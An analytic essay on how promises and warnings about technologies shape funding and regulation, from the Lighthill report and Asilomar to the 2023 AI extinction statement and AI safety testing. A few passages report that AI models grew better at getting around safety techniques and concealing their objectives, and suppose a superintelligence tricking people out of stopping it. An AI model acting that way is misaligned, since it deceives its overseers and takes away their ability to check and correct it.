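In the early 1970s, Britain's main AI research centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, worried about the cost and about promised results that hadn't arrived, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished mathematician but not an AI expert, to assess the field.

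Lighthill spent 39 working days on his report, which the council published in 1973. He supported work on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but severely criticized the research that was supposed to connect them, including work on general-purpose robots. One of his objections was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider can grow so fast that a more powerful computer barely helps.

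Lighthill's report is usually blamed for the first "AI winter", a period of low confidence and little money. Bundy (2019), who had come to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* that it led to drastic cuts around the world. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given him guidance on the direction of his supposedly independent report. If the council already had doubts, the report may have served partly to justify cuts the council wanted to make anyway.

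At Edinburgh, Donald Michie lost the most. He ran large projects there with industrial uses in mind, and was one of the field's most energetic promoters. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that his report had allowed the university's main AI work to proceed very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was not a neutral judge of his own report, but the university did keep its AI research.

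### Japan's promise and the answers to it

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason and converse in ordinary language. It drew its staff from the country's big electronics firms. The project frightened other governments into funding a field that some of them had recently given up on.

Britain's answer was the Alvey Programme, which brought companies and universities together from 1983 to 1990. *To every thing there is a season* (2018), an evaluator's retrospective from the University of Manchester, puts its cost at £350 million, or about £940 million in 2018 prices. John Alvey of British Telecom had chaired the committee that proposed the programme. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill's criticisms in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended a "significant upgrading"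 of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

The AI part of the programme was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Galanos argues that hype about AI moves from one social group to another more than it fades, sometimes helped by a new name for the technical work. Britain fits this account well, since professors had made the promise in the 1960s and civil servants and company executives were making it by 1983.

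The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It was supposed to produce self-driving military vehicles and an electronic assistant for pilots. American computer and chip companies set up a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Rivals that pool their research can violate antitrust law, so Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, which reduced the potential damages for joint ventures that notified the government. Japan's success in selling chips and cars had also alarmed Congress, so the Fifth Generation project was not the only reason for the law.

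The Japanese project ended in the 1990s without producing the machines it had described. Alvey never got money for a second phase, partly because American partners disliked its British-only requirements, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. DARPA moved much of its money from AI to faster computers. But the antitrust law stayed in force, and in 1993 Congress extended it to joint production. Unlike research budgets, which are reviewed every year or so, laws usually remain until someone repeals them.

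### Who gained, and what failure cost them

Established firms benefited from hydrogen and the race with Japan because they had the laboratories and officials needed their cooperation. Newcomers did better when battery cars came back. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *Is California's hydrogen highway a failed experiment?*, Teslas were flooding the market meant for hydrogen cars. For biotechnology, industry-wide output figures can't show whether old or new drug companies gained more influence.

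According to Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, a field that disappoints usually loses attention and money, but nobody is held accountable for the promise unless patients were misled or there was fraud, as at the blood-testing company Theranos. Some fields keep their funding without producing the promised breakthroughs. Others produce results but lose their backers because investors find them dull or because they threaten somebody's business.

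The people who suffered most in these cases had only one thing to promise. In *Competing expectations*, Bakker (2011) blames hydrogen's low standing largely on past overpromising by its own community. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, describe that community struggling to find research money, especially from private sources, after ten years of hype. GM could turn to a plug-in car and go on negotiating with the board, but Michie had no comparable alternative.

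Even the hydrogen community kept some influence. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered preparations for a "hydrogen highway" in 2004, but CalMatters (2020) judged that the hydrogen revolution had never materialized. Governor Jerry Brown nevertheless doubled California's target for hydrogen stations to 200 in 2018, according to Planetizen's *Can Hydrogen Make a Comeback?*. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership (2025) was still proposing targets for vehicles and stations.

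If having alternatives protects a company from its own failed promises, some AI companies are considerably more exposed than others. Google could survive a collapse in expectations of AI because it has a large advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. But this is a guess from a few cases, and Michie was a professor asking for grants, a much weaker position than running a company with customers.

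### The problem with studying failures

Researchers who study hype tend to choose promises that failed, since that is what people usually mean by hype. But a set of cases in which every technology disappointed can't show whether big promises make disappointment more likely.

This bias toward studying failures may hide some of the influence over governance that promises bring. Officials have a reason to stop listening to companies whose promises fail, but companies whose promises come true are rich and understand the technology better than anyone else. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared in its policy on electronic commerce that the private sector should lead. Online business then grew about as much as its promoters had hoped, and the most successful companies became far harder to regulate than any maker of fuel cells.

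The literature is also biased in the opposite direction, because few people write case studies of promises that ministers heard and ignored. It mostly covers promises that have already attracted money or attention, so it makes promises look more powerful than they usually are.

Whether a promise seems to have failed also depends on when the researcher stops looking. Melton and colleagues ended their data in 2013, when electric cars had already disappointed once and the United States was on course to miss President Obama's goal of a million of them by 2015. Battery cars have since become the main kind of zero-emission car. Nightingale and Martin published 16 years before messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19. Some of the search and speech recognition methods that Lighthill thought couldn't cope with real problems were later used in map software and voice assistants, as Maize describes in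 *How to fail and be successful*.

Some studies have better designs because they include a technology that succeeded. Melton and colleagues followed six kinds of alternative fuel vehicle, including hybrids, which gained some market share, but found no indication of whether hype helps or harms a technology overall. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities*, by Budde, Alkemade and Hekkert, compares fuel cell cars with hybrids.

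To study whether promises bring political influence, researchers could take every technology that a government named as a priority in a given past year, before anyone knew how it would turn out. For each one, they could record which companies advised on the rules, what those companies asked for, and whether officials still consulted them ten years later. They would also need to compare these with technologies that nobody made large promises about, because an established company may get a hearing from its regulator without promising anything.

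## How could a warning of catastrophe benefit the company that gives it?

Critics have suggested five ways an AI company could benefit from telling a government that its product might kill everyone. The warning could advertise how powerful the product is, draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or make the company look responsible and expert. It could also present the danger as a technical problem that companies can manage through voluntary standards, or build support for rules that suit the company. The company could gain any of these benefits whether or not the danger is real, and whether or not its executives believe in it.

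### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't describe how AI might cause extinction or ask for any particular law. Over 350 people had signed it, according to an early count in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

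Several of the signatories had an obvious commercial stake. Sam Altman ran OpenAI, Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, Demis Hassabis ran Google's AI unit, and Kevin Scott was the chief technology officer of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Others had no such stake, or had just given one up. Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, had announced that month that he was leaving Google. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, noted that the signatories also included a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice.

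Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry who had voiced such fears only in private. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does now, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to someone shouting "hold me back!" and thought they were bluffing.

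But Rushkoff also told Popular Science that most of the signers meant well, and Calo believed that most were genuinely afraid. These critics objected mainly to the effects the warning would have, so the signers' sincerity doesn't answer their main objection.

### Advertising the product's power

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of emotion recognition software, which supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. His fear assumes that the software works, which is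 what its makers want buyers to believe. A law written in response might protect protesters but still let employers use the software on job applicants.

Merkley had no software to sell, and Vinsel's essay was about critics. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a notice for a podcast on Vinsel's idea, extended it to people who warn about a technology while selling it. Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing" and explained how it could work. If AI is powerful enough to end humanity, a business that doesn't adopt it will fear being left behind, and a government will fear that China might get there first.

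In some older cases, a frightening story helped the thing it described. Audétat argues that a promise becomes more compelling as it becomes more popular, whether from enthusiasm or concern. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 lecture on the future of genetics owes much of its fame to *Brave New World*, the novel in which Aldous Huxley mocked it. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war in 1933, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that someone had to build the bomb before the Nazis did.

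Nobody has shown that warnings of extinction brought AI companies money. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but that growth followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth than the warnings, because it could have both excited investors and alarmed researchers.

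If fear sold AI, more companies would probably have used it in their marketing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover hysterical in 2016, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, has said that he never worried about it. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that even the nuclear power industry always played down the danger of its reactors. He takes this contrast as a sign of how cunning the AI companies are, but it could equally mean that warning people a product may kill them usually hurts sales.

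The charge of criti-hype is partly that the claims are false, so it weakens as they come true. In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Calo could still be right that doomsaying is good marketing, but the danger is now much harder to dismiss as fantasy.

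### Drawing attention away from present harms

In a June 2023 headline that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This distraction argument is probably the most common objection to warnings about extinction.

Kayser-Bril makes the case for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the findings about smoking by asking for more research. AI executives have a new method, he argues: they point to a much larger harm in the future. His evidence is mostly about timing:

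- As late as 2021, when the European Commission listed the risks of AI, it didn't include the collapse of society.
- In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, with rules on problems such as discrimination. None of the executives who signed stopped their own work.
- In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.
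- A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

This is good evidence that the warning reached the top of the European Union, but weaker evidence that it pushed anything aside, since the Union adopted the Act in 2024. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit published it and hundreds of academics and others signed it. Musk may have exploited the fear of AI in 2023, but he didn't invent it then. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are themselves critical of extinction claims, recall that he described AI as "our biggest existential threat" in 2014.

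Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, had already put the general argument into premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, turns public debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
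3. Therefore it distracts people from that harm.

They doubt almost all of this. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussions of their industries, usually by minimizing the risks, so AI executives probably owe their prominence to money and power rather than to their warnings. Politicians kept dealing with present problems. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

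Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported", but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their examples also can't show how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Like the critics of the warnings, one of the paper's authors has a side in this dispute: Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the March 2023 call for a moratorium.

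The same paper assesses two other arguments, about whether extinction needs special attention rather than who benefits. Some critics hold that AI could destroy humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, so it is enough to work on those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study catastrophes to find out which failings matter. Other critics hold that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, beginning with the choice not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent machine could persuade or trick people out of using the later chances. Campaigners for a pause want humanity to use the earlier ones.

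### Measuring distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about various outcomes of AI, including how capable AI was of causing them and how serious they would be.

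The headlines about extinction raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, the same headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms. Only the second experiment produced a result that looks like distraction. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it didn't appear in the larger third experiment. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

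The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study to support the broader claim that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The experiments don't establish that. Concern about present harms increased in the first experiment, but the increase was smaller in the third and well short of significance after the correction.

Reading a few headlines is also mild exposure compared with months of news coverage. And a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, whereas a person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the effects on funding and on regulators' attention remain open. The limited evidence on institutions doesn't favour the critics. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that searches for AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings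 of 2023, and that foundations kept funding groups working on present harms. However, searches and funding might have grown faster without the warnings.

Extinction would be an odd subject for companies to choose if they did want to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get people involved in AI policy, found that campaigns about extinction hadn't produced lasting public mobilization, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

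### Looking responsible and expert

The people who build AI are the obvious experts on the danger of a machine escaping human control, whereas someone who loses a job to a biased algorithm needs a lawyer and perhaps a statistician. Calo worried that talk of extinction "elevates the status of the people closest to AI". The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that companies use such talk to present themselves as concerned with safety, which takes some of the pressure off them to fix the harm they already cause.

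*AI Safety* (Deepak P, 2024) describes how a reputation for safety could protect a harmful product. Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's job application for reasons connected with her sex. The software hasn't malfunctioned and nobody has hacked it, so it might pass a safety test. Unless the system has to explain its decision, she has no way to prove what happened. Deepak P notes that governments asked for little such openness in 2023, and that Biden's order had developers share safety results with the government rather than the public.

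He also thinks that the enthusiasm for safety affected the EU's AI Act, but his evidence is weak. He compares the wording of the 2021 draft with a European Parliament press release from December 2023, which described a deal to ensure that AI "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". That sentence still mentions rights, and the press release is not the text of the law.

Warnings clearly bring some people influence, including people who don't work for AI companies. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bareis and colleagues count the appointment as a sign of how far the extinction narrative has reached into policy, and if they are right, the narrative helped a professor gain influence.

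A company that warns of disaster and carries on building can also look reckless. After a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI follow human intentions, agreed with it. According to The State of AI, he wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee who wanted the company to look competent would probably not publish that. The same site describes Anthropic's talk of existential risk as an easy way to stand out, and the admission might still make the company look more honest than its rivals, as long as they are less frank.

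### Presenting the danger as a technical problem

In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that companies can use computer code to reduce what the law costs them. They can design a product to avoid a rule, as the builders of file-sharing networks did with copyright, or they can try to change the rule, which Wu thought they did mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies also use safety research to change rules. Their best example is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. As they describe it, the companies' position goes in a circle:

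1. A company promises that if tests show a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it will add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted policies of this kind.
2. It describes the tests as scientific and rigorous, so that people can rely on the promise.
3. When lawmakers propose binding rules, it replies that the science of testing is too young. Amodei wrote in 2024, about a California bill called SB 1047, that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
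4. Governments and companies pay for more research on tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous.

Outside testers may not provide an independent check on AI companies. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers, and Britain's AI Safety Institute often doesn't publish its test results. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had reason to rate bonds generously because the banks that issued them paid the agencies. They don't argue that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

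This is hard to reconcile with part of Kayser-Bril's account. He thinks AI companies have dropped the tobacco industry's call for more research, but Yew and Judge quote them making it. The companies seem confident that AI may be dangerous but unsure how to measure the danger. It is the uncertainty that helps them resist a law. A company could make the same argument about testing without mentioning extinction.

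Immature tests are also a real problem, because if a law requires a bad test, a dangerous model may pass it and be certified as safe. Some of the people who warn most loudly have asked for more than voluntary standards. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the technology industry fought the bill, which Newsom vetoed. The institute had also objected to the US government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it saw as a sign that the government was following the industry's lead. The same fear of catastrophe led to both the binding bill and the voluntary agreements, but only the agreements took effect.

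### Building support for rules that suit the company

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how groups with moral and commercial motives can support the same rule. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers made money from them, without the two groups having to meet.

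The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from new competitors. The coalition works better if the Baptists are sincere, so the theory explains how Calo could think that most signers were sincere and still expect the industry to benefit.

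A large developer could gain from regulation that follows a warning of catastrophe, but only if the rules burdened its competitors more than itself. The extinction statement didn't propose any rules, so commercial interests would matter later, when lawmakers decided who needs a licence or how much a test should cost.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* replies that the big money was against regulation. Meta had 30 lobbyists, IBM had about ten working full-time on AI, and Andreessen was spending millions to oppose regulation. This is a good answer to the claim that the technology industry as a whole wanted strict rules. It doesn't answer Yandle's theory, which only requires that some companies expect to gain from the rules. Legal sellers of alcohol had good reason to oppose the Sunday laws too.

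Andreessen isn't neutral either, since his firm has large investments in AI. His side could be the same type of coalition, made up of people who dislike regulation on principle and investors who would profit without it. Bareis and colleagues count him among those who helped move the extinction agenda to the center of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with his campaign against that agenda.

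### Replies to all five accusations

The fear of dangerous machines is older than the AI companies, so they didn't invent it to sell their models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own design, gets better at doing so, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The companies could still benefit from repeating the fear, and OpenAI's founders used it from the beginning to explain why the world needed their laboratory.

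Many of the people who warn of catastrophe have no AI product to sell. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Academics and nonprofit staff have interests too, such as grants and reputations, but these are small compared with a share in a frontier developer and don't depend on AI companies doing well.

A warning from an independent source can still be wrong. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including definitions of dangerous AI that depended on the machine becoming conscious. They ask whether such fears are "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They found the papers by searching two databases of academic journals in September 2024. Technical researchers on AI safety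 often publish elsewhere, so the review is better evidence about what those journals publish than about how dangerous AI is.

Swoboda and colleagues think that warning of extinction is a poor strategy for a company, because voters and lawmakers frightened by the warning would probably demand more regulation. Suppose a warning makes a company worth 10% more but creates some chance that a government will shut it down, leaving it worth nothing. The warning then raises the company's expected value only if the chance of closure is below about 9%.

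Executives might reasonably have put the chance much lower than that in 2023, after no government acted on the call for a moratorium. The company that gives the warning also keeps most of the benefit to its reputation, while a crackdown would hurt the whole industry. The risk of being believed is therefore a better reason to doubt a plot by the whole industry than to doubt opportunism by one company.

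### Warnings in a share prospectus

Anthropic warned of human extinction in its October 2026 prospectus, the same document it used to sell shares, but this is weak evidence for the critics' view of its motives. Shareholders can sue over a serious danger that a company left out of its prospectus, and have much less to sue over if it describes a disaster that never happens. Amodei had already given a probability for human extinction in public, so omitting the risk would have invited lawsuits.

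The length of the warnings isn't a useful clue either. Risks fill nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common in such filings. In the comparison Mills published, the next longest risk section, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

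Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Executives would have approved these warnings to avoid being sued even if they thought the idea of extinction was nonsense, so the warnings don't show whether they fear it.

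The State of AI argued before the filing that the prospectus would be a more serious test than earlier warnings because officers and directors had to sign it. Having to sign deters them from hiding a danger, but not from exaggerating one. Private messages between Anthropic's executives would be better evidence of motive, as would any profitable products they held back when no law required it.

### What each explanation predicts

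The five explanations are easier to test if critics keep them apart, because they predict different things.

| Suggested benefit | What should happen if the explanation is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Investment, sales or job applications rise after a warning, even one from an outsider, by more than the product's results can explain | Investors and customers respond to what the product does and ignore the warnings |
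| Distraction | Hearings, laws and enforcement on present harms decline as attention to catastrophe grows | Work on both grows together |
| Reputation | A company that warns gains more trust and more access to officials than rivals that don't, and loses this advantage once they all warn | Officials consult the largest companies whatever they say about risk |
| Technical framing | Companies support testing institutes and voluntary policies, and oppose binding rules even when compliance is cheap | Companies ask lawmakers to make their own voluntary policies compulsory |
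| Support for suitable rules | Companies support binding rules, and lose interest if lawmakers exempt small competitors | Their support survives the exemption |

A company that prefers voluntary standards should oppose a compulsory safety test, while a company that wants to burden its rivals should support one if the rivals have to take it too. We can't tell from the industry's fight against SB 1047 which motive companies had, because the bill covered only the largest companies and their most advanced models, so a developer hoping to keep small firms out of the market would also have had little reason to want it.

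## Who governed after earlier warnings of disaster?

Most laws on catastrophic risk from AI are too new to show who will gain from them, but some earlier warnings about dangerous technologies are old enough that we can see who made the rules afterwards. In three American cases, scientists or engineers warned about a technology they knew well: nuclear energy, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In two others, a large company resisted other people's warnings and later supported regulation. For each case, we can ask who gave the warning, what they stood to gain, what rules followed, and who ended up with authority over the technology.

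As with promises, historians mostly study the warnings that led to something.

### The atomic scientists

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, warned of an arms race before the United States used it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck argued that America couldn't keep the bomb to itself for long, and that only an international agreement would prevent a race. After the war the scientists also fought over who should control nuclear energy in the United States.

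The first proposal was the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. In October 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Three of the Manhattan Project's most senior physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, considered it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected. Time's *The Atomic Age* described the protesters as behaving like "the world's guilty men" and flooding a House committee with complaints.

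The scientists also had something to gain. Military oversight threatened their future research, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, and they wanted to exchange information freely again. A physicist who felt guilty about Hiroshima would have sent Congress much the same letter as one who was tired of Army censors. But neither stood to make much money, since the bill they preferred put nuclear energy under government control.

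Senator Brien McMahon introduced that bill in December 1945. Its first version represented the views of the project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress turned a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, had these main provisions:

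- An Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians took over the bomb programme from the Army.
- The government became the sole owner of the material that fuels bombs and reactors.
- Information about making either of them was secret from the moment anyone produced it. Passing it on in order to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.
- One committee of scientists and another of military officers advised the commission.

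The scientists had defeated the Army's bill but lost much of the openness they wanted. The physicist Robert Bacher was the only scientist among the first five commissioners. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes an angry letter from Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill. By the spring of 1948 he thought the commission was afraid of displeasing conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

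In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it anyway. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. Because of the warning, officials had listened to the scientists and given them some seats on a committee, but elected officials kept the power to decide.

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to who will govern AI, mainly because the government already owned the bomb and employed the people who built it. A government that wanted similar control over AI would have to take it from private companies. Congress had also seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it didn't have to rely on scientists' warnings about the danger.

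### The biologists at Asilomar

In July 1974, 11 American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*).

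Those at the meeting voted to replace the moratorium with rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments. For some work, researchers would have to use bacteria so weakened that they couldn't survive outside a test tube. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines, with help from a new committee made up mostly of scientists. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their grants.

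Many politicians wanted more than conditions on grants. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, much as one already regulated nuclear energy. The bill died in a House committee, partly because the chairs of the committee and the subcommittee handling it disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after "furious lobbying" by biologists such as Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter asking for the moratorium.

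Critics think the biologists used their warning to keep control of their own field. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, argued that the organizers had turned a broad question about a new technology into a narrow one about laboratory safety, which scientists were the obvious people to answer. For example, the organizers excluded biological weapons from the discussion because, they said, a 1972 treaty already covered them. Yet the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty and sent three scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

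In the chapter "Derailing Legislation" of her book *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" that lobbied against laws that would regulate it, as other industries do. She also questions the scientific meetings that reassured Congress. Their participants concentrated on whether a weakened laboratory strain could start an epidemic, and examined other hazards, such as infections among laboratory workers, less thoroughly.

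Two signers of the 1974 letter, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, also had money at stake. They had invented a basic technique for combining DNA, and Stanford applied for a patent on it that November. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the moratorium and the guidelines delayed the kind of experiment they hoped to profit from, so commercial interest better explains the later resistance to legislation than the original warning.

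Participants tell the story differently. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Walters argues that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, so caution made sense, and that it delayed the research by two or three years at most. The committee met in public, and in late 1978 it gained members from outside science, including Krimsky. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organizers supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary, but Fredrickson kept the committee going.

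The NIH and the scientists it funded held most of the authority that Kennedy's commission would have had. This arrangement seems to have done little harm, because the research turned out to pose no unique dangers. The evidence was already more reassuring in 1977 than it had been three years earlier, so Zinder could have been sincere both when he asked for a moratorium and when he fought a law.

Hurlbut writes in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that people now celebrate Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves. AI researchers held their own conference there in 2017. The model doesn't transfer easily to AI, because the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, whereas frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. Even in the late 1970s, the guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly submitted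 their plans to the committee voluntarily.

### Drexler and nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that people would build machines the size of molecules, which could assemble almost anything atom by atom. He wrote that they might cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. But he warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control and consume the living world, an idea that became known as "grey goo".

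Drexler wanted research money for his version of nanotechnology. In a letter published by Edge, he argued that molecular machines "must be a central priority" of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme President Clinton launched in 2000. He also chaired the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted his ideas. But his frightening account of the technology's power was not enough to win him influence over it.

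By then "nanotechnology" mostly meant new coatings, particles and electronic parts. Many of the chemists and materials scientists who used the word this way thought Drexler's machines were "bunk", as The New Atlantis put it. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize and started a company to make carbon nanotubes, argued that the machines were impossible. In a published exchange with Drexler in December 2003, he also accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children.

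Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that same year. An early version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for building with such machines (Keiper, 2005). The final version instead called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. This puzzled the science writer Philip Ball, since chemists already knew that molecules could assemble themselves. He thought lawmakers had chosen the wording to avoid mentioning Drexler's model (quoted in Nanotechnology Now, 2003). Another commenter, whose remarks the Foresight Institute reproduced, dismissed any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

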